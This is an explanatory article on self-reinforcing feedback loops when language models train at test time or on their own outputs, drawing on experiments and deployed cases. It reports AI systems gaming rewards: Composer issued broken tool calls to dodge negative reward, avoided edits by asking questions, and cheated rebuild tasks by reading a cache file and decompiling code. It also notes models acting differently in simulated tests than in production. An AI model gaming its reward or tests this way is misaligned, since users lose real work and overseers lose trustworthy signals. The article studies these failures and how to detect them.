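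In Tetris, where new blocks keep arriving, keeping the board tidy keeps it predictable. After 3,000 rounds of training, the SMiRL agent played almost perfectly and did not lose, matching an agent trained on the game's own reward. Agents rewarded for seeking novelty instead built increasingly varied piles of blocks and played worse over time. SMiRL agents also learned to dodge fireballs in the video game Doom and to keep a simulated humanoid from falling off a cliff.

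In one experiment, as in the unit tests, an agent has to do worse at first to do better later. Enemies chase the agent through a maze, and it can escape to a quiet room whose doors move from one episode to the next. Searching for the doors exposes it to more surprising states early in the episode but leads to much lower surprise later. The agent learned to search for the doors when it was given an added bonus for exploration. Without the bonus, it did not explore enough to reach the room.

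These skills come from the environments, which Berseth and colleagues chose because they become disordered unless the agent acts. In a stable environment, an agent can get the same reward by doing very little, which is why they expected SMiRL to do poorly on most Atari games. A code repository is more like a stable environment, so a coding agent with this reward could get a high reward by rerunning one test.

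Training language models on their own majority votes creates a related incentive. *Can Large Reasoning Models Self-Train?* notes that a model could earn the maximum reward by giving the same response to every question. The model would be seeking easy targets by making its own labels predictable, but it would not be changing its later inputs, because the questions are fixed.

### Outer loops on fixed text and on a model's own output

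Write $\bar{\ell}(W_0; x)$ for the average loss when a model starts from weights $W_0$ and trains on text $x$ as it goes. An outer loop can minimise this over existing documents, with distribution $P$, or over text that the model produces while it updates, with distribution $q_{W_0}$:

$$J_{\text{fixed}} = \mathbb{E}_{x \sim P}\big[\bar{\ell}(W_0; x)\big], \qquad J_{\text{rollout}} = \mathbb{E}_{x \sim q_{W_0}}\big[\bar{\ell}(W_0; x)\big].$$

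The first expression describes the outer loop that Tandon and colleagues used, in which the weights cannot change which texts appear.

Suppose two candidates for the coding agent's starting weights both have an average loss of 1.8 nats on existing documents. On their own session logs, the first averages 1.5 nats because it keeps opening unfamiliar files, and the second averages 0.2 because it reruns one failing test. The fixed-text loop scores them equally, but a loop that uses their own logs gives the second a better score.

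This preference appears when the outer loop uses the loss to reward the tokens that produced the text, or when it keeps the versions whose own text had the lowest loss. A developer could do the second unintentionally by trying several versions of an agent and keeping the one with the lowest loss on its own logs. Adding self-generated text to the outer loop's training set would not by itself create the preference. If the outer loop treats each generated text as given and computes only how to predict it better, it leaves out the effect of the weights on the text, just as the inner loop does.

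Recent systems train on a model's own output in the outer loop, but score it differently. In *Reinforced Fast Weights via Next-Sequence Prediction*, Hwang, Wu and colleagues (2026) have language models with fast weights continue a real document for several tokens, and reward continuations that resemble the real one. The model's text cannot change the document, so the model gets no reward merely for producing text that is easy to predict. However, the usual measure of resemblance uses the model's own internal representations, so it is slightly less independent of the model than an exact match would be.

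*Self-Adapting Language Models* (Zweiger, Pari and colleagues, 2025) rewards a model for writing its own training data. The model reads a passage, writes out its implications, trains on them, and then answers questions about the passage without seeing it. The outer loop reinforces the training texts that led to the best answers. This raised accuracy from 33.5% to 47.0%. In a second experiment, the model chose how to transform a puzzle's examples and which training settings to use. On eight puzzles, 72.5% of its choices led to a correct answer, compared with 20% without the outer loop's training. An outer loop can therefore teach a language model to choose its training data for its effect on the model's later score. The score came from questions with known answers, so text that was merely easy to predict would not have helped.

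The agent in *METTA* (Najar, Hasani and colleagues, 2026) is the closest match to a test-time learner scored on its own behaviour. It gets several attempts at each task, and during each attempt its TTT layers take gradient steps on a stream that includes its own actions and the states that follow. The outer loop uses PPO, a standard reinforcement-learning method, which credits each action with later rewards and trains the layers through their own updates. The fast weights reset after every attempt, but summaries of past attempts remain.

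PPO's score is the task reward, and the agent's behaviour is consistent with that. In mazes with a reward only at the goal, it visited 45% of the open area, compared with 25% and 33% for two attention-based agents, and it repeated less of its route from one attempt to the next. An outer loop that rewarded predictable inputs would favour exploring less and repeating more of the route. The agents also differ in architecture, so the comparison can't show how much the choice of score contributed.

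| | Outer loop scores the model on | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Tandon and colleagues | Existing documents | Prediction loss |
| Hwang and colleagues | Its continuations of existing documents | Resemblance to the real text |
| Zweiger and colleagues | Questions, after training on data it wrote or chose | Correct answers |
| Najar and colleagues | Its own attempts at a task | Task reward |
| Berseth and colleagues | Its own path through an environment | Prediction loss on that path |

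No published work appears to have trained a language model as in the last row, with an outer loop that rewards low test-time training loss on text the model helped to produce. No one appears to have repeated Krueger and colleagues' unit tests with language models either. The evidence that an outer loop can reveal a learner's incentive to change its data comes from very small learners, and the claim that an outer loop on fixed text keeps this incentive hidden rests on a mathematical argument.

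That argument covers only what training rewards, and a capable model might still do something its training never rewarded. *Joint Scoring Rules* (2024) points out that a predictor could steer outcomes without any gradient through its influence if it had learned to search among possible predictions and pick the one with the best expected score. Researchers could also use a unit test to check for this in language models. In the test, a model could choose an output that raises its loss by some nats now but makes the following text much easier to predict. Researchers would compare how often models choose that output after an outer loop that uses fixed text and after one that scores the models on their own text.

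## What has been observed in deployed systems

Each case below has some parts of a closed loop in which a deployed system runs test-time training on a self-supervised loss, but none has all of them. The coding company Cursor comes closest, because it trains its model on users' responses to it. But it uses rewards instead of a prediction loss, and it releases a new version after each round of training. At OpenAI, a verbal habit spread from one release to the next. Chatbots with web search have read pages about their own earlier behaviour, and this affected their answers but not their weights.

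### Cursor's five-hour cycle

Cursor's model, Composer, edits code and runs commands at a user's request. *Improving Composer through real-time RL* (Jackson, Trapani and colleagues, March 2026) describes how the company trains it on live use. Cursor collects billions of tokens from users' interactions with the current version, converts users' responses into rewards and adjusts all the model's weights. It then runs the new version through its test suites and releases it if there are no significant regressions. The cycle takes about five hours, so Cursor can release several versions a day. Because the cycle is short, nearly all the training data come from the version being trained, which makes the training more reliable.

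Composer's edits affect how users respond, those responses change its weights, and the new weights produce the next edits, forming a closed loop. Unlike next-token updates, Cursor's training can also teach Composer to influence its own score, because the rewards depend on what happens after each output.

### Two ways around the reward

Composer often has to call tools, for example to read a file or run a terminal command. Cursor originally discarded any training example in which the tool call was invalid. Composer learned to make an invalid call on tasks it was likely to fail, because a discarded example earned no negative reward.

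Suppose success earns a reward of 1, failure earns −1, and Composer has a 20% chance of success. A genuine attempt then earns −0.6 on average. In the simplest form of reinforcement learning, discarding an example has the same effect as giving it a reward of 0, so discarding broken calls makes them more likely. Cursor solved the problem by counting broken calls as negative examples. If a broken call also earns −1, a genuine attempt is again the better choice.

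Here, the model's output determined which examples it trained on. The same is true of a test-time training system that skips repetitive text, but that system doesn't reward the model for producing text that gets skipped.

The second problem was that Composer learned to ask clarifying questions instead of making risky edits. Part of the reward depended on the code it wrote, so it could avoid a penalty by writing none. Some of the questions were presumably useful, but because of a quirk in the reward, nothing pushed the model back towards editing. Its editing rate would have fallen sharply if Cursor hadn't noticed the trend through monitoring and changed the reward.

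### Whether real users expose cheating

Cursor tested the method on Composer 1.5 with A/B tests, which give different versions to different users over the same period. Cursor's measure of whether the agent's edits stay in the codebase rose by 2.28%, follow-up messages expressing dissatisfaction fell by 3.13%, and response delays fell by 10.3%. The company gave no sample sizes or margins of error.

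The first figure is also hard to interpret if it counts only the edits the agent made. Suppose 60 of 100 requests are easy and 40 are hard, and users keep 90% of the edits on easy requests and half of those on hard ones. If the agent edits every time, users keep 74% of its edits. If it asks a question instead of editing on half of the hard requests, the figure rises to 80%, although the agent has completed less work.

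Jackson and colleagues accept that live training increases the risk of reward hacking, which means earning a high reward without doing what the reward was meant to encourage. But they argue that a model is less likely to get away with it, because real users are trying to get something done and will object, whereas a simulated environment just gives a cheating model a higher score. Cursor's Federico Cassano says in Sequoia Capital's *How Cursor Trained Composer on Fireworks* that models can also sometimes tell that a simulated environment is fake, and that they behave differently there than in production.

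The argument works only if the reward captures what users want, as Jackson and colleagues state. The reward failed to do that in both problems. Broken tool calls may well have annoyed users, but Cursor had discarded those examples. For the clarifying questions, the company credits its monitoring with catching the problem and doesn't mention complaints. Users also can't object to faults they don't notice, such as a security hole in code that runs correctly.

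Cursor is the only source for the method, the problems and the gains. A course by Daily Dose of Data Science also describes the five-hour cycle, but it repeats Cursor's account.

Cursor has not said in its later announcements whether the cycle is still running. *Introducing Composer 2.5*, from May 2026, reports more reward hacking, this time on artificial tasks in which the model had to rebuild a deleted feature. In one case, the model recovered a deleted function's signature from a leftover cache file. In another, it decompiled Java code to reconstruct an interface. Monitoring tools found both. These tasks had no user to object, which fits the company's view that cheating is easier in simulation, but the cases do not show that users would have caught the cheating.

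Grok 4.5, a model that Cursor trained jointly with SpaceXAI, came out in July. Cursor's *Introducing Grok 4.5* says the training data included trillions of tokens from Cursor, some of them from developers' interactions with agents. Agents' outputs therefore reached the training data of a later model, though the announcement does not say which agents wrote them.

### A habit that spread between releases

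OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) reports that use of the word "goblin" in ChatGPT's answers rose by 175% after GPT-5.1 launched in November 2025. Much of this came from an optional "Nerdy" personality, which produced 2.5% of all responses but 66.7% of the uses of "goblin". It used the word about 78 times as often per response as the rest of ChatGPT did.

OpenAI traced the habit of mentioning goblins and gremlins to a reward meant to encourage the Nerdy style. In 76.2% of the datasets it checked, answers that mentioned either creature tended to get a higher reward. OpenAI then tracked the words during training. The reward applied only with the Nerdy instructions, but mentions rose by nearly the same proportion without them.

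The company describes a feedback loop in which the reward made such answers more common, some of them became examples for further training, and that training strengthened the habit. The examples used to fine-tune GPT-5.5 often mentioned goblins and gremlins. That model never had the Nerdy personality, yet it mentioned the creatures more often than GPT-5.4 did.

The comparison with and without the Nerdy instructions shows that the habit spread beyond the setting where OpenAI rewarded it. It doesn't show how much the reused answers contributed, because both sets of samples came from the same weights and reinforcement learning alone could have spread the habit. OpenAI's remedy doesn't show this either, because the company removed the reward and filtered the training data at the same time. Training a version with the reward but without the reused answers would have separated the two causes.

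### Chatbots that read about themselves

A web search can also return a model's own published text to it. On 8 July 2025, xAI's chatbot Grok called itself "MechaHitler" in posts on the social network X. Michigan Public's *Elon Musk's AI chatbot, Grok, started calling itself 'MechaHitler'* (2025) linked this behaviour to a new instruction not to avoid politically incorrect claims. xAI removed the instruction the same day.

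Five days later, a user reported that the premium version, Grok 4 Heavy, gave its surname as "Hitler". According to an xAI statement quoted by Willison (2025), a software developer who writes about AI, Grok has no surname, so it searched the web and found a viral meme about the earlier posts. Tech Edition's *Grok chatbot now barred from referencing Elon Musk or calling itself Hitler* adds that, according to xAI, Grok also drew on news articles about the scandal. The instruction still had effects after it was removed because the posts and the reaction to them were still online.

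xAI's statement described a second problem of the same kind. When users asked Grok for its opinion, it sometimes searched for what xAI or Elon Musk had said and tried to match it. The company responded to both problems by changing the instructions, adding a line that told Grok not to take its answers from the stated beliefs of past versions. The pages themselves remained available to search.

A similar case occurred with Microsoft's Bing chatbot in February 2023. Ars Technica (2023) reported that the bot could find and analyse news coverage of itself, and that its replies sometimes included objections to that coverage. In one conversation, a Reddit user confronted it with the site's article about a student who had tricked it into revealing its hidden instructions. According to the dates in Willison's *Notes from Bing Chat*, the article appeared three days before the user described the conversation.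 The user brought up the coverage in this case, whereas Grok found the meme after an ordinary question.

False claims can also pass from one company's chatbot to another's. In March 2023, Bing said that Google's chatbot, Bard, had been shut down (Willison, 2023). Bing cited a news article about a tweet that showed Bard making the same claim, which Bard had based on a joke in an online comment.

In all these cases, the text entered a model's context but did not change its weights. If the model had been running test-time training on everything it read, it would also have taken a gradient step on the meme or the false report. The cases show that the public route can work within days, but not how often it does. People noticed these answers because they were outrageous or plainly false, and an ordinary claim could follow the same route unnoticed.

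### How often AI search tools find AI-written pages

Allaham and Diakopoulos (2026), in *Synthetic Sources?*, measured a related quantity, the share of AI-written pages among the sources that AI search tools cite. They put 712 questions about politics, health and the environment to four tools and extracted the text of 19,154 cited pages. A detector classed about 16% of these pages as AI-generated. The share was 7.3% for ChatGPT, 9.4% for Perplexity, 14.7% for Gemini and 27.8% for Copilot.

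The true share is probably higher. The detector missed 31% of 105 articles from sites that journalists had identified as publishing AI-written news. If it also missed 31% of the AI-written pages cited and flagged no human-written ones, the true share would be about 23%.

Tools also retrieve more than they cite. *Characterizing Web Search by Conversational LLM Agents* (2026) found that agents cited between 1.7% and 40% of the pages their searches returned, depending on the platform and test setup. The agents favoured well-known sites, and AI-written text is more common on obscure sites, so the uncited results may well contain more of it than the cited ones.

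Ordinary search engines also return many machine-generated pages. *DeGenTWeb* (2026) reports that 13.6% of the sites Bing returned for 10,000 how-to queries in 2025 consisted mostly of machine-generated text. At least one of these sites appeared in the top ten results for 43.8% of the queries. Their median position was 12, compared with 11 for other sites. The study's detector would miss more of them today, because it failed to recognise any of the test sites that the researchers built with several 2026 models, including GPT-6 Sol and Claude Opus 5.5.

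Yu, Kim and Kim (2026), in *Retrieval Collapses When AI Pollutes the Web*, warn that search results could enter a cycle of declining quality, in which AI-written pages first crowd out other sources and low-quality or malicious pages then get through. In one of their controlled experiments, a keyword-based ranking method exposed about 19% of the harmful content, while rankers built on language models suppressed more of it. These results help show how a search system handles polluted data, but they don't measure how far the cycle has gone on the real web.

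None of these measurements identifies which model wrote a page. Copilot's 27.8% could include many pages written with the models behind Copilot, or almost none. A page can be part of a model's loop only if that model's outputs influenced it, and a person might have written some of these pages after reading the model's answers.

### The missing comparison

If the share of AI-written pages among a chatbot's citations rises, the chatbot's own published answers could have caused some of the increase, but so could everyone else's use of AI. *The uneven rise of AI-generated web content* (Visokay, Pan and colleagues, 2026) estimates that about 24% of crawlable web pages contained AI-generated or AI-edited text in August 2026. The share had been rising by 8.1 percentage points a year since January 2025. Suppose an audit found that 8% of a chatbot's citations were AI-written one year and 16% the next.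 A chatbot that cited pages at random would show much the same increase, even if nobody had ever posted one of its answers.

Let $Y_1(t)$ be the share at time $t$ in the actual world, and $Y_0(t)$ the share there would have been if the chatbot's outputs had stayed private. Then the change between two dates is

$$Y_1(t_2) - Y_1(t_1) = \big[Y_1(t_2) - Y_0(t_2)\big] + \big[Y_0(t_2) - Y_1(t_1)\big].$$

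The first bracket is the effect of the chatbot's outputs by the second date. If those outputs had no effect before the first date, the second bracket is outside change. An audit measures only the total on the left, because nobody can observe $Y_0(t_2)$ without rerunning the public web without the chatbot's answers. In the experiments with text streams, a frozen copy of the model could do the writing to provide this comparison.

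A/B tests solve part of the problem. Cursor's two groups of users worked during the same period, so outside events should have affected both about equally. But the test measured the combined effect of all the differences between the two versions of Composer, including improvements that extra training would have produced without any feedback. Cursor doesn't report the comparison needed to isolate the effect of feedback, which is between a version trained on users' responses to itself and one trained on their responses to a checkpoint that never changed.

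Even that design would not work for text that returns through the web. If half of a chatbot's users had a different version, answers from both versions would end up on the same sites, and both versions would find them in searches.

An unusual phrase can show where a text came from. Grok's own posts started the link between Grok and "MechaHitler", so the link's route back to Grok is fairly clear without a comparison. A coding agent's published fix for a date parser has no such marker, and another programmer might have written the same fix anyway.

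## Which deployment conditions complete or break the loop

A developer who can't measure feedback after release can still check beforehand which links of the loop a deployment contains. Six conditions matter. Experimenters have varied four of them and measured the results, but the case for the other two rests mainly on reasoning.

| Condition | When it strengthens the loop | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
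| Path from outputs to inputs | The current weights write or select what arrives next | Experiment |
| Place in the loss | The system trains on that text | Experiment |
| Retention | Updates last through many rounds | Experiment |
| Independent data | It is scarce or arrives in bursts | Experiment |
| Shared or private weights | Unclear | Reasoning, with experiments on related systems |
| Speed of the world's response | The response arrives before the next update | Reasoning and mathematical models |

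### Whether outputs return and enter the loss

The evidence is clearest for the first condition. When Luo and colleagues had a frozen copy of the model write the training text, over 98% of the added loss disappeared, even though the learner still trained on machine-written text.

A system can also receive its own output but leave it out of training. Luo and colleagues tested this kind of source filtering on a stream that mixed real and generated chunks. When every chunk was labeled correctly, the model ended at a loss of 3.807 nats. They then mislabeled a growing share of the chunks, so the filter kept some generated chunks and dropped some real ones. With 12% of the labels wrong, the loss rose by less than 0.01 nats. With 62% wrong it reached 3.924, and with all of them wrong it reached 4.254.

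A filter that removes the model's own text from its training data can tolerate a few random errors, but errors in a real log would not be random. A coding agent's log records who sent each message, so the agent's own messages are easy to exclude. The likely errors all come from missing the agent's text when it returns inside something else, such as a file the agent edited an hour earlier. Text that returns through the public web usually has no label showing that the model wrote it.

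### How long updates last

Luo and colleagues also tried resetting the fast weights to their starting values at fixed intervals. Resetting every eight chunks removed 94% of the damage, leaving 0.17 nats. Resetting every 32 chunks removed 36%.

Frequent resets also discard useful learning. On real text, resetting every eight chunks kept only 44% of the benefit of lasting updates. Eight chunks is the length of this model's attention window, so the weights hold little that the model could not read directly, and the long-term memory that is the main reason for using test-time training is mostly lost. Pulling the weights partway back after each step is less drastic, but like any such penalty, it introduces a lasting bias.

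A model can keep a weight change but lose the fact it was meant to learn from it. *Beyond Update Counts* (Zhao, Yin and colleagues, 2026) tested separately whether a model learns a new fact, still recalls it later, and leaves unrelated answers alone. In all six selected settings with small adapters, the models learned the facts but later failed to recall them and changed unrelated answers. With ROME, another editing method, the models retained the facts in all 13 settings but also changed unrelated answers in every one. These side effects are enough for a feedback loop, since any lasting change in the outputs can change later inputs.

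The number of updates alone is a poor guide to accuracy. Zhao and colleagues compared 24 schedules with the same number of updates on one 760-million-parameter checkpoint. Accuracy on a retrieval task ranged from 19.7% to 34.2%, depending on how often each layer changed.

### How much independent data arrives, and how evenly

In another experiment, Luo and colleagues replaced some of the 105 generated chunks in a stream with real ones and kept every update. Harm is the extra loss from keeping the updates on generated chunks, which was 1.19 nats with no real chunks. The table lists the schedules by the longest run of generated text.

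| Real chunks | Spacing | Longest generated run | Harm remaining |
|---|---|---|---|
| 33 (31%) | Even | 3 chunks | 6% |
| 21 (20%) | Even | 4 chunks | 7% |
| 11 (10%) | Even | 8 chunks | 37% |
| 33 (31%) | Bursts | 12 chunks | 60% |
| 5 (5%) | Even | 17 chunks | 87% |
| 0 | – | 105 chunks | 100% |

When the 33 real chunks came in bursts, ten times as much harm remained as when the same chunks were evenly spaced. Hardt's mixing model predicts no difference, because it depends only on the number of real chunks.

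The prediction fails because it assumes each update has the same effect wherever it comes in the stream. Zhao and colleagues prove that, for every starting point, the number of updates of each kind determines the final weights regardless of order only if swapping any two updates makes no difference. Updates on generated text don't meet this condition. In a closed loop, a single such update does far more damage late in the stream than early.

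In theory, uneven data could do some harm. In Lee and Zrnic's analysis, the stable point can move when the share of outside data changes, even if the outside source stays the same. But this can't explain the result, because the data switches between real and generated chunks more often with even spacing than with bursts.

A better explanation is attention, which covers about eight chunks at a time. If no generated run is longer than three chunks, at least two of those eight are real, but during a run of 12 the model sometimes sees only its own text. Luo and colleagues found that seeing real text helps even when the model doesn't train on it. They replaced every eighth chunk with text that the model read but did not learn from. Real passages lowered the final loss by 1.57 nats compared with leaving the slot empty, while random tokens and text from a frozen copy made no clear difference. In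 a separate comparison, 48% of the damage remained when the model read real text this way.

All six schedules fall in order of their longest run, but this pattern comes from one small model, eight books and a single bursty schedule. The estimate for that schedule is also imprecise, with a 95% interval from 0.37 to 1.16 nats. A larger model might tolerate much longer runs.

Outside data also needs to stay relevant. Lee and Zrnic simulated a credit scorer on a mix of applicants who adjust their finances to suit the model and a second group who don't. Increasing the second group's share reduced the scorer's excess loss when that group stayed the same, but increased the loss when the group's make-up changed at random every round.

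### Whether users share the weights

No published experiment appears to compare shared and private weights in a closed test-time training loop. If the model wrote 60% of the text in every user's log, it also wrote 60% of the pooled text, so training one shared set of weights on all the logs does not dilute its influence. Averaging over many users reduces random noise in each update but doesn't remove a bias such as the one truncated sampling introduces. Sharing weights also spreads any mistake to every user.

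In the closest experiment, which used full retraining, Hodel and West (2025, *Epistemic diversity across language models mitigates knowledge collapse*) split a fixed amount of text among 1, 2, 4 or 16 small models and retrained them for ten rounds on their pooled output. A single model predicted human text best for the first few rounds, then got worse faster than the larger groups. Over all ten rounds, four models did best on average. Using real text for a tenth of each round's data also helped, but less than using more models. The main runs used beam search, which strongly favours likely text, so the best number of models might differ with other ways of generating text.

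With private weights, a developer can delete one user's adapter. Li (2026) argues in *User as Engram* that a single weight change trained on several users' facts can't be split afterwards into separate changes for each user. Even an adapter trained on one user's facts more than tripled a 1.2-billion-parameter model's loss on unrelated text, though Li trained it for 1,500 steps per fact, far more than test-time training would use. Li's alternative stores each fact in table rows that the model reads only after a particular phrase. This left the loss on other text almost unchanged, so it limits which later outputs an update can affect.

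Labels that identify the user may not keep users' preferences separate either. In *Learning from Others, Acting for You* (2026), agents with a shared memory sometimes applied other people's preferences, even though each entry named its source and the instructions forbade it. Those entries were notes in the context, whereas weight updates carry no such labels.

### How quickly the world responds

A file changes as soon as an agent edits it. Traffic settles within hours of a new navigation system's introduction, according to Kehrenberg and colleagues, while loan applicants may take years to adapt to a new credit model. *On the Impact of Performative Risk Minimization for Binary Random Variables* (2025) uses the term "slow deployment" for cases where society adapts to one model before the next replaces it. At the other extreme, a model that updates every thousand tokens and reads public reactions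 may update thousands of times before anyone responds.

If people's reactions push the outcome towards the forecast, as in a bank run, a delay slows the drift and makes it harder to notice. But a delay can make a stable system unstable if their reactions push the outcome away from the forecast.

Suppose each extra point of congestion in a traffic forecast keeps enough drivers at home to lower actual congestion by two points. After every observation, the service moves its forecast a tenth of the way towards the observed level. If drivers react at once, each update multiplies the forecast's distance from the stable point by 0.7. If traffic instead reflects the forecast from twenty updates ago, the service keeps correcting an error it has already corrected, and the forecast's swings grow.

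Farina and Perdomo extend their stability result to data that depend on every model deployed so far, as a listener's taste may depend on years of music recommendations. The result still requires a no-regret learner, and a neural network updated in small steps may not be one.

Resetting a model's weights does not break the loop if its outputs influence public data that it trains on after the reset. A forecasting model could reset its weights every night and still train next week on the reactions to today's forecast. Errors could then build up in the public record, although not in the weights.

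### Testing an update before keeping it

Resets and source filters never check whether an update is any good. Luo and colleagues propose a method called Settlement that does:

1. The model computes an update $\delta$ from a chunk as usual but holds it back, leaving the current weights $W$ in use.
2. The system waits for a passage $q$ of independent real text. If none arrives, it uses real text saved from earlier.
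3. It measures the loss on $q$ with and without the update, keeping everything in the model's attention the same:
$$A = L(q; W) - L(q; W + \delta).$$
4. If $A$ is zero or more, the update becomes permanent. Otherwise the system discards it.
5. It tests the next waiting update on top of those it has already accepted.

The last step was essential. Luo and colleagues tested 113 updates from real text separately against the same starting weights, and all of them passed. But adding them all together made the model 1.09 nats worse than with no updates.

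On generated streams, Settlement accepted 22 of 936 updates in the 125-million-parameter model and 18 of 312 in the 760-million-parameter model. About half would have passed if the updates had been as likely to help as to hurt. The final loss was much lower than in the closed loop and within 0.07 nats of the loss of a model that discarded every update on generated text. Discarding every such update would have been simpler and worked about as well.

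Settlement is more useful when some updates are worth keeping. On a stream of real text, it accepted 89 of 113 updates and lowered the loss by 0.053 nats, slightly more than the 0.045 nats from keeping all 113.

On the mixed stream, source filtering with correct labels did slightly better than Settlement, with a loss of 3.807 nats against 3.820, so a developer with reliable labels has little reason to run the extra tests. But Settlement's loss stayed below 3.83 however many labels were wrong, and it was clearly better than filtering once 39% were wrong. With every label reversed, Settlement still accepted all the real updates and none of the generated ones, which is surprising because it used the same labels to find its validation text. Filtering also can't help when all the updates come from an agent's own actions. In that setting, testing on task scores prevented the collapse on household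 tasks.

Validation worked less well in a harder setting. In *Beyond Endpoint Performance*, Lin, Liu and colleagues (2026) studied trading agents that rewrite their own skills and memories in simulated markets based on real cryptocurrency data. In half of the markets, the agent's trades moved later prices. The researchers compared accepting updates freely with accepting them only after evidence of improvement and no regressions. They then tested every proposed update on unseen episodes.

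| | Open acceptance | With safeguards |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful updates accepted | 12.4% | 6.2% |
| Improvements rejected | 0% | 16.5% |
| Accepted updates that helped | 9.3% | 29.5% |
| Validation agreed with later tests | 56.9% | 55.8% |

The safeguards halved the number of harmful updates, but validation was no better at predicting later results. Lin and colleagues conclude that the safeguards worked mainly by accepting fewer updates.

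The two findings are compatible. Settlement measures prediction loss over many tokens, and in the main experiments its validation text resembles the final test text. A few trading episodes give a much noisier signal, and later episodes can differ from earlier ones. A deployed agent's tasks are probably closer to the trading case, so its developer should first measure how well validation scores predict later performance.

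### Four deployments

| Deployment | Own output in the loss | Updates last for | Independent data | Loop |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Document reader | None, normally | One file | The whole file | Broken |
| Long fiction session | Nearly everything | One session | The user's opening and notes | Complete and fast |
| Coding agent with a lasting adapter | Mixed with other text | Weeks or longer | Requests, colleagues' code, some test results | Complete, with varying strength |
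| Publishing forecaster | Through news coverage | Weeks or longer | Hard to find | Complete but slow |

**The document reader** trains on a file that existed before the model opened it, then discards the updates. The experiments on real text match this case well, and updating gave a small benefit in them. If someone gave the reader a report it had drafted, it would train on its own output, but it would discard those updates before the next file.

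**The fiction session** resets too, but by then the model may have written a whole novel. *With Greater Text Comes Greater Necessity* (Wang, DM and Cai, 2024) proposed this use of test-time training. The method trains a temporary adapter on the text so far and discards it when the work is finished. In a test on published novels, the adapter lowered one model's perplexity by 13.2% on passages beyond the 500,000th token. This shows that adapting to a human author's book helps, but not what happens when the model writes the book.

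Their translation test comes closer to a closed loop, because the adapter trained on each segment after the model had translated it. But each segment of about 512 tokens also brought in new human-written source text, much like the evenly spaced chunks in the later experiment. In English-to-Chinese translation, the score for overlap with the novelists' original Chinese rose from 11.5 to 24.7.

A model writing fiction alone gets no independent text. In Luo and colleagues' streams, keeping the updates did little harm over the first 8,000 or so generated tokens, roughly a long chapter, but damage built up over the many chunks that followed. An author who adds a passage every few thousand tokens would break up the runs of generated text, although those passages would respond to the model's story and so would not be fully independent. Settlement also has a drawback here. If the validation text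 comes from other people's novels, remembering the heroine's name won't improve the model's score, so the test could reject updates the user wants.

**The coding agent** meets every condition for a loop, but how fully it meets them changes from hour to hour. Most of its training text comes from outside when it reads a colleague's code, but almost none does when it reruns a failing test on its own patch. The daily average of the outside share could seem acceptable even if the agent trained on its own text for long stretches, so its developer should monitor the longest stretch as well as the average.

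The developer could hold updates in a temporary copy and test them on bugs that people had fixed before the agent joined the project. Current systems don't always act on the results of such tests. *In-Cell Learning* (2026), for example, describes lasting weight changes that a developer can undo by subtraction. It runs validation during the sequence but doesn't yet use the scores to choose which changes to keep.

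Subtracting a bad update also can't undo everything it led to. If the update taught the agent to blame the date parser, later updates started from the altered weights, and the agent's patches are still in the repository. *Safety in Self-Evolving Agents* (Chen, Feng and colleagues, 2026) reviewed hundreds of papers and found little evidence on repairing what an agent derives from a bad update. Zhao and colleagues recommend recording which updates came before each answer, which would at least show the developer which patches to check.

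**The forecaster** publishes predictions, then trains on news that may quote them, dispute them or report events they influenced. News from before the first forecast is independent of the predictions and could serve as a check on general ability, but it doesn't cover the current events that the forecaster most needs to learn about.

A forecaster can get new independent data from outcomes that were settled before its forecast came out but became public afterwards. If a statistics office has already collected last month's employment survey, a forecast published today can't change the answers. The forecaster should train on the official figure rather than on articles about it, which may discuss the forecast. Events that forecasts can't affect, such as rainfall, also provide independent data, but learning to predict rainfall may not help much with predicting elections.

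For events that people can influence, the developer could withhold a random sample of forecasts, as in a counterfactual oracle, and train or validate only on those. A forecaster that answers 200 questions a month and withholds 5% of its forecasts would get ten such outcomes a month, too few to detect a small improvement. Published forecasts might still affect some of these outcomes, since a forecast about one bank can affect depositors at another. To prevent this, the developer would have to withhold forecasts for whole groups of related questions and keep other copies of the model from answering them.
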